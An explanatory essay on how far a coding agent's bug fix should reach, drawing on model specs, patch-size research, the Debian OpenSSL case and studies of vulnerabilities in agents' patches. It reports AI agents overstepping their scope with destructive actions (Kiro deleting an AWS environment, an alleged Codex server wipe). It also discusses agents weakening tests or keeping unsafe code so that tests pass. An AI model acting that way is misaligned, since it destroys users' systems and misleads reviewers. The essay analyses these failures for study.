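OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. It explains in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar overall. Three of the details bear on scope:

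- OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from "root" level, which users can't override, to "user" level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but passes on Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.
- Models must still treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even in what looks like a test. This rule stays at root level.
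- Models shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating or by acting indirectly. An agent that may not edit a file therefore shouldn't write a script that edits it.

The revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also deals with what users would want if they thought about it longer. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it mustn't treat its prediction of the user's choice as an actual choice. This suggests that an agent that spots a second bug should mention it and leave the code alone. According to KIberblick's German article on the revision, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should also separate what the user said from what the model inferred. When something is unclear or an action would be costly, they should state their assumption or ask. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when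 a supplier's bank details have changed.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules. They see firm rules as most useful where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgement may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. They also distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and ask Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions.

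That principle alone doesn't settle what to do about a second bug. The user presumably wants working code, which is a reason to fix it, but also a patch without surprises, which is a reason not to. Askell and Carlsmith's test for when to use rules is more helpful here. A wrong variable name wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, while deleting a production database may destroy a company's data, so a firm rule is far better suited to deleting databases than to naming variables.

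### Six hard cases

When an agent notices a change that the bug report doesn't clearly cover, it can make the change silently, make it and say so, only report it, or ask first. Making the change silently is almost never the best choice, because it saves the user only one sentence of reading and leaves the reviewer to discover the change without being told. Asking gives the user the most control, but it holds up the work, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. The table gives a judgement for each case, based on the norms above.

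| Case | Usually best | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same bug in a neighbouring function | Only report it | The bug report describes the problem in general terms |
| A vulnerability nearby | Only report it, in private | The agent's own fix opens the hole |
| A root cause in a shared function | Make the change and say so | Code outside the project calls the function |
| An old test that expects the bug | Make the change and say so | The test seems to protect something else |
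| A dependency upgrade | Ask first | The project's instructions allow upgrades |
| A formatter that rewrites the file | Undo the formatting | The project requires the formatter |

Suppose `parse_time`, the function next to `parse_date`, also crashes on empty text. The kernel's rules would probably allow both repairs in one patch, because they are the same change made in two places. OpenAI's 2025 rules wouldn't, if the user mentioned only dates. If the agent makes the second repair and says so, a reviewer who doesn't want it has to separate it from the first. If the agent only reports the problem, the user can request the repair with a one-word reply. The agent gains nothing by asking before it finishes the date fix, because that fix doesn't depend on the answer. But a report that "the import crashes on blank fields" covers both functions, so repairing only one would leave the fix incomplete.

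Suppose the birth-date form pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so an attacker could run their own commands. A silent repair is especially bad here, because the maintainers won't know to warn users or check whether someone has already exploited the flaw. If the agent describes the repair in a public pull request, attackers learn about the flaw before users have the update. So the agent should tell the developer privately and wait for a decision.

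But the agent's own fix can create a security hole, as the `parse_date` fix does for keys with a blank expiry date. The agent should then edit the key check so that it still rejects those keys, and explain the edit, because this preserves the behaviour the user already had. If the agent only reported the problem, the user would receive a patch that is unsafe to merge.

A bug's root cause may be in code that other parts of the program share. If a user reports only that the birth-date form crashes when left blank, the agent can check for a blank in the form or repair `parse_date`, which the key check also uses. OpenAI's 2025 principle of narrowly tailoring actions favours changing the form, but every other caller would still crash on empty text. An agent that can read all the calls should normally repair the shared function and list the calls it checked, including the one in the key check.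 If other projects also call the function, the agent can't inspect those calls, so it should ask first, or repair the form and report the deeper cause.

Suppose a user reports that `parse_date("")` should not raise an error, but an old test requires it to. The agent has permission to update the test because the user explicitly stated the new behaviour. If it only reports the conflict, the suite fails and somebody else has to finish the job. The agent should also point out the old expectation, since a reviewer who finds an unmentioned change may reasonably suspect that the agent weakened the test to get a pass. If the test were named `test_blank_expiry_is_rejected`, the agent would have a reason to ask first, because whoever wrote it seems to have been worried about access rather than dates.

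Sometimes the bug is in a library that the project depends on, and a newer version fixes it. The upgrade may change one line in the project's files but bring in thousands of lines of other people's changes. Those changes don't appear in the patch, so a limit on patch length would not catch them. Mentioning the upgrade in the summary helps, but a reviewer who sees a single changed line may not look any further. The agent can try the upgrade in a separate copy of the project, confirm that it fixes the bug, and then ask whether to apply it. If nobody is available to answer, a small workaround with a note is easier to reverse than the upgrade.

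Formatters, which standardise spacing and line breaks, are the easiest case. Running one on a file nobody has formatted before can turn a two-line fix into 400 changed lines. Mercurial's developers list a bug fix combined with reformatting as an example of more than one change. Mentioning the reformatting in the summary barely helps, because the reviewer still has to find the two-line fix among the 400 changed lines. There's little point in asking whether to keep the formatting, since the agent can undo it. If the project requires the formatter, the agent can put the formatting in a separate patch before the fix.

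### Actions outside the patch

An agent with access to live systems can do damage that doesn't appear in any diff. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a customer-facing system at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the outage lasted 13 hours, and Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

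Amazon rejects this explanation and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The newspaper's sources described at least two outages involving AI tools, while Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption in its rebuttal, according to GeekWire.

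These accounts differ more about blame than about events. Amazon explains why Kiro was able to do the damage, and the newspaper's sources explain why it chose to, so they could both be right. The incident could be both an access problem and an autonomy problem, although the spokesperson called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". An agent's scope is what someone has agreed it may do, which can be narrower than what its access controls allow. An agent whose access lets it delete an environment still has to decide whether the request calls for that.

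Without seeing the engineer's request, outsiders can't tell whether Kiro exceeded it. The request would have authorised the deletion if it was to rebuild the environment, but not if it was to fix a small fault. If Kiro asks for approval by default, someone presumably approved the deletion or had switched off the prompt. Either would be a reason not to rely on approval prompts alone, especially given OpenAI's worry that people get used to clicking yes.

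OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also suggests that an agent about to do something irreversible should back up the current state, do a dry run where possible, and keep a clear record of its actions and how to reverse them. It should prefer an approach that the agent itself can undo. For example, a coding agent might create a new environment next to the old one and delete the old one only after the new one works.

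A more recent complaint about OpenAI's Codex involves a much clearer request but weaker evidence. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger alleges that the agent wrecked the software that starts and manages the server's other programs, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is one person's unverified account. If it is accurate, the agent plainly exceeded its scope, because rebooting a server doesn't involve destroying anything on it.

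### How well models follow the rules

On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall in tests of compliance with its Model Spec. Earlier models scored lower, but OpenAI expects part of that gap because it has changed the Spec since training them. KIberblick notes that OpenAI also admits the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

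The overall score is of limited use for judging whether a model stays within scope, because it combines respect for the chain of command with honesty, prohibited content, sensitive situations and general quality of work. Two models could both score 87 even if one regularly edited files nobody had mentioned and the other never did.

To measure whether agents stay within the scope of a request, researchers would need requests with clear boundaries and a record of every command the agent runs, and would have to judge each action against the request. The studies of extra behaviour in agents' patches come closest, but they judge those patches against the developers' patches. The developers had permission to change whatever they liked in their own project, so a match with their patch doesn't show that the agent had permission to make the same change.

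## The argument for the smallest change, premise by premise

Kernel maintainers, Google's reviewers and OpenAI all want a bug fix to contain little besides the fix, though for different reasons. Put together, the reasons make this argument:

1. Larger changes break more than smaller ones.
2. Smaller changes are easier to review.
3. An agent doesn't know all the constraints that the existing code satisfies.
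4. The request covers only the fix.

Therefore, among the patches that fix the bug, the agent should choose the smallest.

The premises are mostly true, although the evidence for the first is weaker than it looks. The conclusion is a bigger problem, because a patch can seem to fix a bug without doing so, and a very short patch can change a lot of behaviour.

### Do larger changes break more?

*Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, by Purushothaman and Perry, found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes to a two-million-line subsystem of a telephone switch were faulty, compared with nearly 50% of changes to more than 500 lines. The study was a check on a software expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. It used 72,258 records, each covering the changes that one request made to one file, and counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines.

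Some of that difference may come from the method. *TraceJIT* (Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2024) points out that a larger change has more code for later fixes to touch. If bugs turned up at random across the subsystem, the 500-line changes would still be blamed more often. Purushothaman and Perry considered whether later fixes were repairing older faults, but ruled this out after looking at a sample.

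Risk also grows much more slowly than size. If each line carried a 4% risk, a 500-line change would almost certainly contain a fault. A 50% chance over 500 lines is about 0.14% per line. An agent would therefore gain nothing by submitting those lines as 500 separate patches. The type of edit matters too, since adding one line caused an error about 2% of the time and modifying one line nearly 5%.

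Purushothaman and Perry also state that roughly 40% of bug fixes introduced more bugs, far above the rate that Yin and colleagues found in operating systems. The 40% seems to come from a chart of lines that developers changed a second time, so it probably leaves out fixes that nobody changed again.

Nagappan and Ball, in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, found that the raw amount of change hardly predicts defects. They compared 2,465 compiled components of Windows Server 2003 with the versions in its first service pack. Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines, explained only 5% of the variation in defects per thousand lines, while relative measures, such as changed lines as a share of the component's total, explained 81%. Part of that 81% may be an artifact of the arithmetic, because they divided both the changed lines and the defects by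 the component's size. They also measured whole components over a long period, so the result doesn't show how risky any single patch is.

The largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* by Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, analysed more than 250,000 individual changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. A change was more likely to introduce a defect if it touched more files or added many lines relative to the size of those files. In four of the open-source projects, bug fixes were riskier than other changes. But in the commercial projects, changes that touched more files had a lower predicted risk per changed line. Large changes are more likely to contain a defect, but they can have fewer defects per line.

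None of these studies shows that the size of a change itself causes the faults, because large changes also tend to come from hard tasks. In three of the projects Kamei and colleagues studied, more experienced developers were more likely to introduce a defect, perhaps because they get the hardest code, but in three others they were less likely to.

In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that patch size is linked to difficulty. They gave five models bugs from Python, Java and C++ projects and scored the size of each developer patch by its files, blocks and lines. For every model in every language, the developer patches were larger on average for the bugs the model failed to fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Python, the average score was 11.0 for failed tasks and 5.3 for solved ones. The agents never saw these patches, so the patches' size can't have caused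 the failures.

Researchers have to compare patches for the same bug to separate the effect of patch size from that of the bug's difficulty. Smith and colleagues made this comparison by trimming GenProg's patches and found no significant difference on held-out tests. DirectFix's simpler repairs did cause fewer regressions than SemFix's, but those tools differ in other ways. An unneeded edit probably adds some risk, but nobody has measured well how much safer an agent's patch becomes when somebody cuts it from twelve lines to two.

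### Are smaller changes easier to review?

The evidence for this premise is better. In Zhu, Lim and Kan's study, developers who compared pairs of repairs nearly always found the one with less excess editing easier to review. It also makes sense that a reviewer who has to find two important lines among forty will take longer and may miss something.

Line count is still a crude measure of reading effort. Wrapping a block in a new `if` re-indents every line, so `diff` may show forty changed lines that a reviewer can check in seconds, while a one-line change to a function with sixty callers can take an afternoon to check.

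In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new experiment, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most changes. Monperrus says that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and cites research at Microsoft which found that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors. When an agent has written hundreds of lines, people tend to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Monperrus proposes that other agents review routine changes, including bug fixes, and that people review only high-risk changes, new designs and code with legal consequences.

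If Monperrus is right, saving a person ten minutes of reading is no longer much of a reason to keep a patch short. But if people can't properly check hundreds of plausible lines, one response is to give them fewer. Monperrus also discusses a risk of replacing human reviewers with agents, which may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the patch, especially if both run on related models. So the premise holds wherever people still review patches, and probably holds more weakly where they don't.

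### What the agent doesn't know

People also break constraints they don't know about. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor to pytest, a Python testing tool, who changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment (a private folder of installed packages). The new code looked for Python's standard marker file, but environments made with conda, a popular package manager, didn't have one. As a result, pytest ran test files that belonged to installed packages. The change passed review, and users reported the problem 23 days later.

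An agent is often in a worse position than that contributor. GPT-5.6, for example, redesigned decorators without knowing that it had written them for an earlier request. Old code can also look pointless or faulty when it isn't. Debian's developers badly weakened OpenSSL's encryption keys by removing lines that a checking tool had flagged. Such mistakes are a good reason not to edit code that the fix doesn't involve.

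Not knowing every constraint is a poor reason for an agent to assume that a short fix is complete, because the agent also doesn't know every place where the bug occurs or what else will go wrong once it changes one line. It can learn more about all of these by reading the callers, the history and the tests, without making the patch any larger.

The fourth premise has a similar limit, because a request to fix a bug authorises the whole fix, however many lines that takes. Most people report a symptom only in the place where they saw it. If the same fault makes three pages show the wrong date, a user who mentions one page would presumably be annoyed to find the other two still wrong.

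### Small patches that don't fix the bug

According to the argument, the agent should choose the smallest of "the patches that fix the bug". But the agent can only choose among patches that pass the tests it has, and the smallest of those is often wrong. For example, the repair system Kali deleted code to produce patches that passed the tests but were wrong.

Sonwane and colleagues built a collection of wrong patches to check whether agents' tests would reject them. Most came from failed attempts by small or older models. For Python, they also had Gemini 2.5 Flash insert bugs into correct patches. The average wrong Python patch adds about four lines and removes two, while the average developer patch adds 17 and removes eight. In Java, the average wrong patch adds six lines and the average developer patch adds 75. These averages cover different sets of tasks, and a few huge patches probably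 raise the developers' averages, but they still show that a short patch isn't a sign of a correct one.

A language model sorted 100 of the wrong Python patches into six categories. Four of them describe faults that a very small patch can easily have:

- The patch works in the wrong layer, for instance by adjusting a function's output when the fault is in its input.
- It fixes only some of the affected paths, such as the JSON export but not the XML export.
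- It removes or reverses a check, such as the one that stops people with deactivated accounts from logging in.
- It mishandles unusual values, for example by treating `None` as empty but not empty text.

The other two are broken contracts, where the patch changes behaviour that other code relies on, and undisciplined edits, which include unrelated changes, duplicated code and tests altered to match a faulty program. Undisciplined edits were the largest group, so this sample also gives plenty of support to the usual advice to keep patches focused. The shares are weak evidence about current agents because of how the researchers produced the patches.

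Patel and colleagues tested newer models for a related failure, in which a patch completes the requested task but introduces a defect. They collected 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first made a change and the second, typically about three months later, repaired a defect the first had introduced. The researchers gave an agent only the first task, then ran the tests for that task and the tests from the later repair.

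Eleven models resolved 60.7% of the tasks on average, but they resolved the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 24.5%. When told about the defect and asked to repair it, five of the models succeeded 91.2% of the time, so they could usually write the missing code once they knew it was missing.

In one task, a library builds classes from a list of fields, and the agent has to swap two steps. One step calls a user-supplied function that often returns a generator, a Python object whose values can be read only once. After the swap, the library reads the generator twice and gets nothing the second time. All eleven models missed the one-line change that later fixed this by storing the values in a tuple. The request didn't mention generators, so an agent that kept strictly to the smallest edit would leave that line out.

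Patel and colleagues chose only tasks where the original developers had introduced the defect themselves, so the 14.8% is not the rate at which agents' patches are sound. The developers' own patches would score zero on these tasks. Just over half of the tasks were bug fixes, and most of the rest were new features. The score also doesn't penalize needless defensive code, so an agent could raise it by adding checks everywhere.

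Doing more can also make an agent fail the original task. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed and revised its own finished patches, the share that both resolved the original task and avoided the later defect rose from 18.4% to 24.1%, but the share that resolved the original task fell from 84.4% to 69.8%. In a task from aiohttp, a Python web library, a prompt to consider unstated edge cases led Claude Opus 5 to anticipate the later repair, but also to do some extra tidying that broke the original task's tests.

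### A one-line guard and a ten-line fix

`parse_date` reads `85-03-14` as a date in 2085, and this bug shows how a small patch can hide a symptom. Suppose the project stores each date of birth as the customer typed it and calls `birth_date` whenever it needs the date. The profile page uses this function to show the customer's age, and the shop uses it to refuse anyone under 18. On 5 December 2026, a user reports that a customer born in March 1985 has an age of −59.

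An agent could add one line to the profile page:

```diff
 age = years_between(birth_date(customer, today), today)
+if age < 0: age += 100
```

The page now shows 41, which is right. Or the agent could correct the date where the program reads it, which changes ten lines:

```diff
+def parse_birth_date(text, today):
+    """Read a date of birth, which can't be in the future."""
+    born = parse_date(text)
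+    short_year = text.strip()[2:3] in ("-", "/")
+    if short_year and born > today:
+        born = born.replace(year=born.year - 100)
+    return born
+
 def birth_date(customer, today):
-    return parse_date(customer.born)
+    return parse_birth_date(customer.born, today)
```

The table shows the age on the profile page and the shop's decision for four stored dates.

| Stored date of birth | Before | With the one-line guard | With the ten-line fix |
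|---|---|---|---|
| `85-03-14` | −59, shop refuses | 41, shop refuses | 41, shop accepts |
| `1985-03-14` | 41, shop accepts | 41, shop accepts | 41, shop accepts |
| `12-06-01` | 14, shop refuses | 14, shop refuses | 14, shop refuses |
| `2085-03-14`, a typing error | −59, shop refuses | 41, shop refuses | −59, shop refuses |

A test that loads the profile page and expects 41 would pass with either patch, so the argument for the smallest change favors the guard. But with the guard, the shop still refuses a 41-year-old. The guard also changes the age shown for the customer who typed `2085`, which nobody had complained about. Staff can tell from an age of −59 that something is wrong with that record, but 41 looks plausible and may not be the customer's real age.

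Even with the longer patch, a customer born in 1924 who types `24` gets an age of 2, because 2024 isn't in the future. The bug report doesn't cover that case, and the agent could mention it without fixing it.

### Smallest text or smallest change in behaviour

A third patch, as short as the guard, could change one line in `parse_date` so that it adds 2000 to years below 50 and 1900 to the rest. The customer born in 1985 would then get the right age and could use the shop. But the code that checks access keys also calls `parse_date`, and it would treat a key with an expiry date of `60-01-01` as having expired in 1960. A customer born in 1940 who types `40` would still have a negative age. Both this patch and the guard are shorter than the remaining patch, which is the only one of the three that does no harm.

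Choosing the smallest change in behaviour would rule out the edit to `parse_date`, but counting changed results wouldn't distinguish the other two patches, because each changes two results in the table. The user would want both of the longer patch's changes but only one of the guard's. A better rule is therefore to correct the reported fault wherever it has an effect, and then change as little other behaviour as possible.

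This rule sometimes requires a longer patch. For example, the extra edit that keeps the key check rejecting blank expiry dates adds text but reduces the patch's effect on the program.

But the behavioural rule is much harder to check. A script can count the lines in a diff and reject a patch that exceeds a limit, whereas a comparison of behaviour covers only the inputs tested. Morita and colleagues recorded which lines of two Java libraries started or stopped running in the tests after each change. Running the tests with this recording took under five minutes per change for one library and about 74 minutes for the other.

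Their results also suggest that a small change in behaviour isn't necessarily safe. In the slower library, the researchers counted the lines that a change hadn't edited but that started or stopped running because of it. The median was 117 lines for changes that later needed a fix and 201 for changes that didn't. The researchers had expected the opposite and can't explain the result. Counting which lines run only roughly measures what users notice, so this doesn't refute the rule, but nobody has yet shown that following the rule leads to fewer faults.

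The rule also depends on how someone reads the report. A reviewer might decide that a report about a customer's age doesn't cover the shop, and Wang and colleagues found that issues are often unclear on such points. An agent can use that uncertainty to describe almost any extra edit as part of the fix, but a ten-line limit would make this harder.

Length is still useful as a tie-breaker and as a warning. If two patches behave the same, the agent should submit the shorter one. If a one-sentence report leads to a 300-line patch, the reviewer should ask why before reading it. In the case of the customer with an age of −59, the agent should submit the ten-line fix and explain in a sentence that the shop was using the same wrong date.

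## Security properties that a fix can break

Even a short patch can do serious harm if it breaks a security property, and a project's tests seldom catch the damage.

### Why functional tests rarely protect security

Tests try only some inputs, but a security property must hold on all of them. For a program f, the two requirements look like this:

tests: f(x₁) = y₁, f(x₂) = y₂, …, f(xₙ) = yₙ

security property: for every input x, running f on x never causes B

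Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs the test writers chose, y₁ to yₙ are the correct results, and B is the forbidden outcome, such as one customer reading another's documents.

Suppose the shop that uses `parse_date` also lets customers download their invoices. The download function accepts only names made of letters, digits and hyphens, followed by `.pdf`. The shop then starts to sort invoices into yearly folders, and a user reports that asking for `2026/march.pdf` raises an error. An agent could stop the error by loosening the check:

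```diff
 def read_invoice(customer, name):
-    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9-]+\.pdf", name):
+    if not re.fullmatch(r".+\.pdf", name):
         raise ValueError("bad invoice name")
     return open(f"invoices/{customer.id}/{name}", "rb").read()
```

The new pattern accepts any text that ends in `.pdf`. The tests pass because the reported invoice now opens, older invoices still open, and the function still rejects `march.exe`. But the pattern also allows path traversal, which uses `..` ("the folder above") in a file path to reach files in other folders. A customer who asks for `../117/march.pdf` gets an invoice that belongs to customer 117.

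None of the usual checks on collateral change would flag this patch, because it has one unit, the task's test fails without that unit, and the user asked for the error to stop. A safe fix would be slightly longer, for example the pattern `(\d{4}/)?[A-Za-z0-9-]+\.pdf`, which allows a four-digit folder before the filename and no other folders.

A developer who had thought of `../117/march.pdf` could have written a test that caught the faulty patch, but the test would cover only that attack. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) points out that a failed security test proves that a program has a flaw, but no set of tests can try every malicious input. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the same problem for patches meant to fix a known vulnerability, which may only suppress the crash caused by one recorded attack. Missing even a one-in-a-billion input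 matters for security because attackers search for inputs that ordinary users may never enter.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to repair code that built an operating-system command from outside input, which let attackers add their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

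The researchers ran seven agent frameworks on security-related Python tasks and confirmed 170 such failures in 1,030 runs. In about 52 of these failures, or 5% of all runs, the agent introduced a new weakness. In the other failures, it left out a defence or added one that was too weak. All the frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and every task concerned security, so the 5% is a poor estimate of how often current agents introduce weaknesses when fixing ordinary bugs.

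### Two deleted lines in Debian's OpenSSL

In 2006 a maintainer at Debian, which publishes a version of Linux, removed two lines from OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. A program that creates an encryption key needs numbers that nobody can guess. OpenSSL gets them from a pool into which it mixes unpredictable data. This line did the mixing:

```c
MD_Update(&m, buf, j);
```

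The Debian Wiki explains that the same line appeared in two functions but did different things. In `ssleay_rand_add`, `buf` held fresh unpredictable data, which the line added to the pool. In `ssleay_rand_bytes`, `buf` was the space for the function's output, so the line mixed in whatever that memory already contained, which OpenSSL didn't rely on.

Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, warns when a program reads memory before writing anything to it. OpenSSL set off these warnings, which made it harder to debug programs that used the library. The maintainer disabled both copies of the line to silence the warnings. Disabling the copy in `ssleay_rand_bytes` did no real harm, but disabling the one in `ssleay_rand_add` kept the unpredictable data from reaching the pool.

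The only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,767 that Linux gave each running program. The generator could therefore produce only 32,767 different streams of random numbers on a given type of machine, or 98,301 across the three relevant types that Debian ran on. A key made from one of these streams has only about 15 bits of randomness, however long it is. An attacker can generate every possible key of a common type and length in advance and try each one, and people soon published lists of the weak keys.

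Debian uploaded the first vulnerable version of its OpenSSL package on 17 September 2006, according to Weimer's (2008) security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian published the advisory on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months after the upload. By then the faulty version had reached Debian's stable release and, according to the US-CERT alert *TA08 137A*, other systems built on Debian, including Ubuntu.

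Installing the corrected package didn't repair existing keys, so Weimer advised users to recreate all of them. The advisory also counted a strong DSA signing key made elsewhere as compromised if its owner had used it to sign something on an affected machine, because each DSA signature depends on a secret random number.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch this flaw. The weak keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, and a test that compared two new keys would normally have passed because the two runs would have had different process IDs. Finding the flaw required comparing many keys. If process IDs were evenly spread, a little over 200 comparable keys from different machines would have had an even chance of containing a duplicate.

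The patch was small enough to pass any reasonable size limit. The maintainer had also raised the change with OpenSSL's developers, and nobody had objected. The Debian Wiki attributes the lack of objections to confusion about which mailing list to ask, followed by misleading answers.

This case shows that a tiny patch can do great harm, but not that a larger one would have been safer. An even smaller patch, which disabled only the line in `ssleay_rand_bytes`, would have left the keys strong. The maintainer couldn't have found that patch by restoring one line at a time and running functional tests, because the tests would probably have passed either way. Finding it required knowing what `buf` contained in each function, and an agent asked to clear a tool's warnings would need to find that out too.

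### Vulnerabilities in patches for ordinary issues

To find out how often such damage happens by accident, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 issues, in a study they last revised in November 2026. They used the SWE-bench tasks, which serve as a test set, and about 19,000 more issues from a separate training set. Their method relies on static analysers, which search code for dangerous patterns without running it:

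1. Save every file that a patch touches, as it was before the patch and as it is afterwards.
2. Run three analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) on both versions, and keep only the findings that are new.
3. Take a majority vote. Drop a file unless at least two of the three analysers report something new in it.
4. Inspect the remaining findings by hand, and discard false alarms and anything in tests or temporary scripts.

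In the last step, one researcher assumed that an attacker could control a function's inputs and then looked for a check that would stop an attack. "Confirmed" therefore means that a person found the threat plausible, not that anyone carried out an attack.

| Author of the patches | Issues attempted | Confirmed new vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Training and test sets | 135 | 131 |
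| Developers | Training and test sets | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | Test set | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Test set | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | Test set | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | Test set | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | Test set | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | Test set | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | Test set | 2 | 2 |

Llama 3.3, an open-weight model run without agent tools, introduced about 11 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers did on the same issues. Both rates were low, at roughly 0.6% of issues for Llama and 0.06% for the developers. The counts for GPT-5.4 nano and the developers, three and two, are far too small to show a difference.

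The last four rows are agents. OpenHands looks much worse than the others, but 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities are in three issues, and its patch for one of those was more than 500,000 lines long. The other nine are spread over eight issues. The researchers also excluded 122 flagged items in tests, scripts for reproducing the bug, and packages that OpenHands had left in the repository. Excluding them makes sense in a study of repaired code, but a maintainer who merged such a patch without reading it would also get those files.

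More than half of Llama's vulnerabilities were command injections, in which outside text can end up in an operating-system command. The next most common was the use of `eval`, which runs text as program code. In one issue for Qiskit, a quantum-computing library, Llama used `eval` on user-supplied text, whereas the developers' code strictly cleaned that text first.

Another issue was a request for stronger password hashing, which scrambles passwords before a program stores them. The project already used Argon2, a method designed to make guessing slow. Llama added a hasher based on SHA-256, which lacks that protection, and a password check based on MD5, an old and fast method. A test that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't could pass with any of these methods. The difference would matter only after somebody stole the hashed passwords and started guessing.

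OpenHands did something similar in Django. Certain rules on database fields included a sort order, and Django put the keyword for "descending" in a part of the query where it isn't allowed. The developers' fix removed the sort order before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and pasted field names directly into the query text. Two analysers flagged this as a risk of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Programmers normally write these field names themselves, so an attacker would first need a way to influence them, but the patch still removed a protection that Django already had.

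The elevenfold gap between Llama and the developers depends heavily on the filtering. The study's totals are 1,440 new alerts for Llama's patches and 1,398 for the developers', although the counts for each tool don't add up to these figures. The majority vote then removed 87% of Llama's alerts and 99% of the developers'. Sajadi and colleagues rechecked 60 alerts that only one tool had raised and found that six pointed to newly added insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. The sample is too small to correct the totals, but the developers' true count must be higher than the reported 12, and the real ratio could be well below eleven.

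The set-up probably also put Llama at a disadvantage. The researchers gave each standalone model the files that the developers had changed and told it to write them out in full. A model that reproduces a thousand lines has many chances to replace safe code with unsafe code.

The study also includes patches that failed to fix the issue. The four agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the test set, so some of the vulnerable patches may have failed the tests and would never have reached a reviewer. The share of passing patches that add a vulnerability would be more useful to anyone who merges only patches that pass.

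### Wider edits and incomplete reports

Llama's vulnerable patches touched an average of 1.72 files, compared with 1.25 for its patches in general, but contained fewer lines of Python (1,740 against 2,218). OpenHands's vulnerable patches averaged 344 files, compared with 11 for its patches in general, mostly because of a few extreme patches. The other agents and GPT-5.4 nano also averaged more files in their vulnerable patches, but each had four or fewer such patches.

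Edits in several files may be riskier because the model has to track how data passes between them. Some of this pattern could also come from the method, since the analysers have more chances to agree when a patch touches more files. Either way, the number of files seems a better warning sign than the number of lines. The Debian patch would have passed both checks, since it changed only two lines in one file.

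Vulnerable patches also often came from incomplete bug reports. Of the 101 bug reports behind Llama's vulnerable patches, 96% described what the program did wrong, but only 65% gave steps to reproduce the problem and 40% stated what the program should have done. All six reports behind OpenHands' vulnerable patches included all three. Missing information may help explain Llama's insecure fixes, because a model has to guess the intended behaviour if the report doesn't state it. However, the researchers didn't label the reports behind safe patches, so it's unclear whether 40% is unusually low. They did compare code examples, which appeared in 47% of the issues behind vulnerable patches and 59% of all issues, a weak association.

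These were genuine issues, but malicious bug reports can also lead agents to write insecure patches.

### What the analysers can't see

A static analyser looks for problems such as an unsafe function or a path from outside input to a database query. Many security properties depend instead on who may do what, and when. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of agents' repairs to vulnerable code, describes flaws of this kind, where each request looks fine but a sequence of them bypasses a rule.

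The `parse_date` fix that gives keys with a blank expiry date permanent access is another example. The patch adds a check and a `return None`, which appear in many safe programs. To flag the patch, an analyser would have to detect that the key check treats `None` as "never expires". This method can also miss harmful deletions, because it looks for new warnings and removing a useful line may not create any. The Debian patch made one tool's warnings go away.

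The counts in the table are therefore lower limits for both people and models. Nobody knows whether agents or people make more of the mistakes that analysers miss.

### Measurements on newer agents

Apart from GPT-5.4 nano, the models in that study are old. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and three of the four agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several 2026 studies cover newer models or real projects, but none measures how often a frontier agent adds a vulnerability while fixing an ordinary bug.

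*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compared the code before and after 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 public projects. It found 22,687 new security issues in 5,142 of the commits (1.7%). The tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

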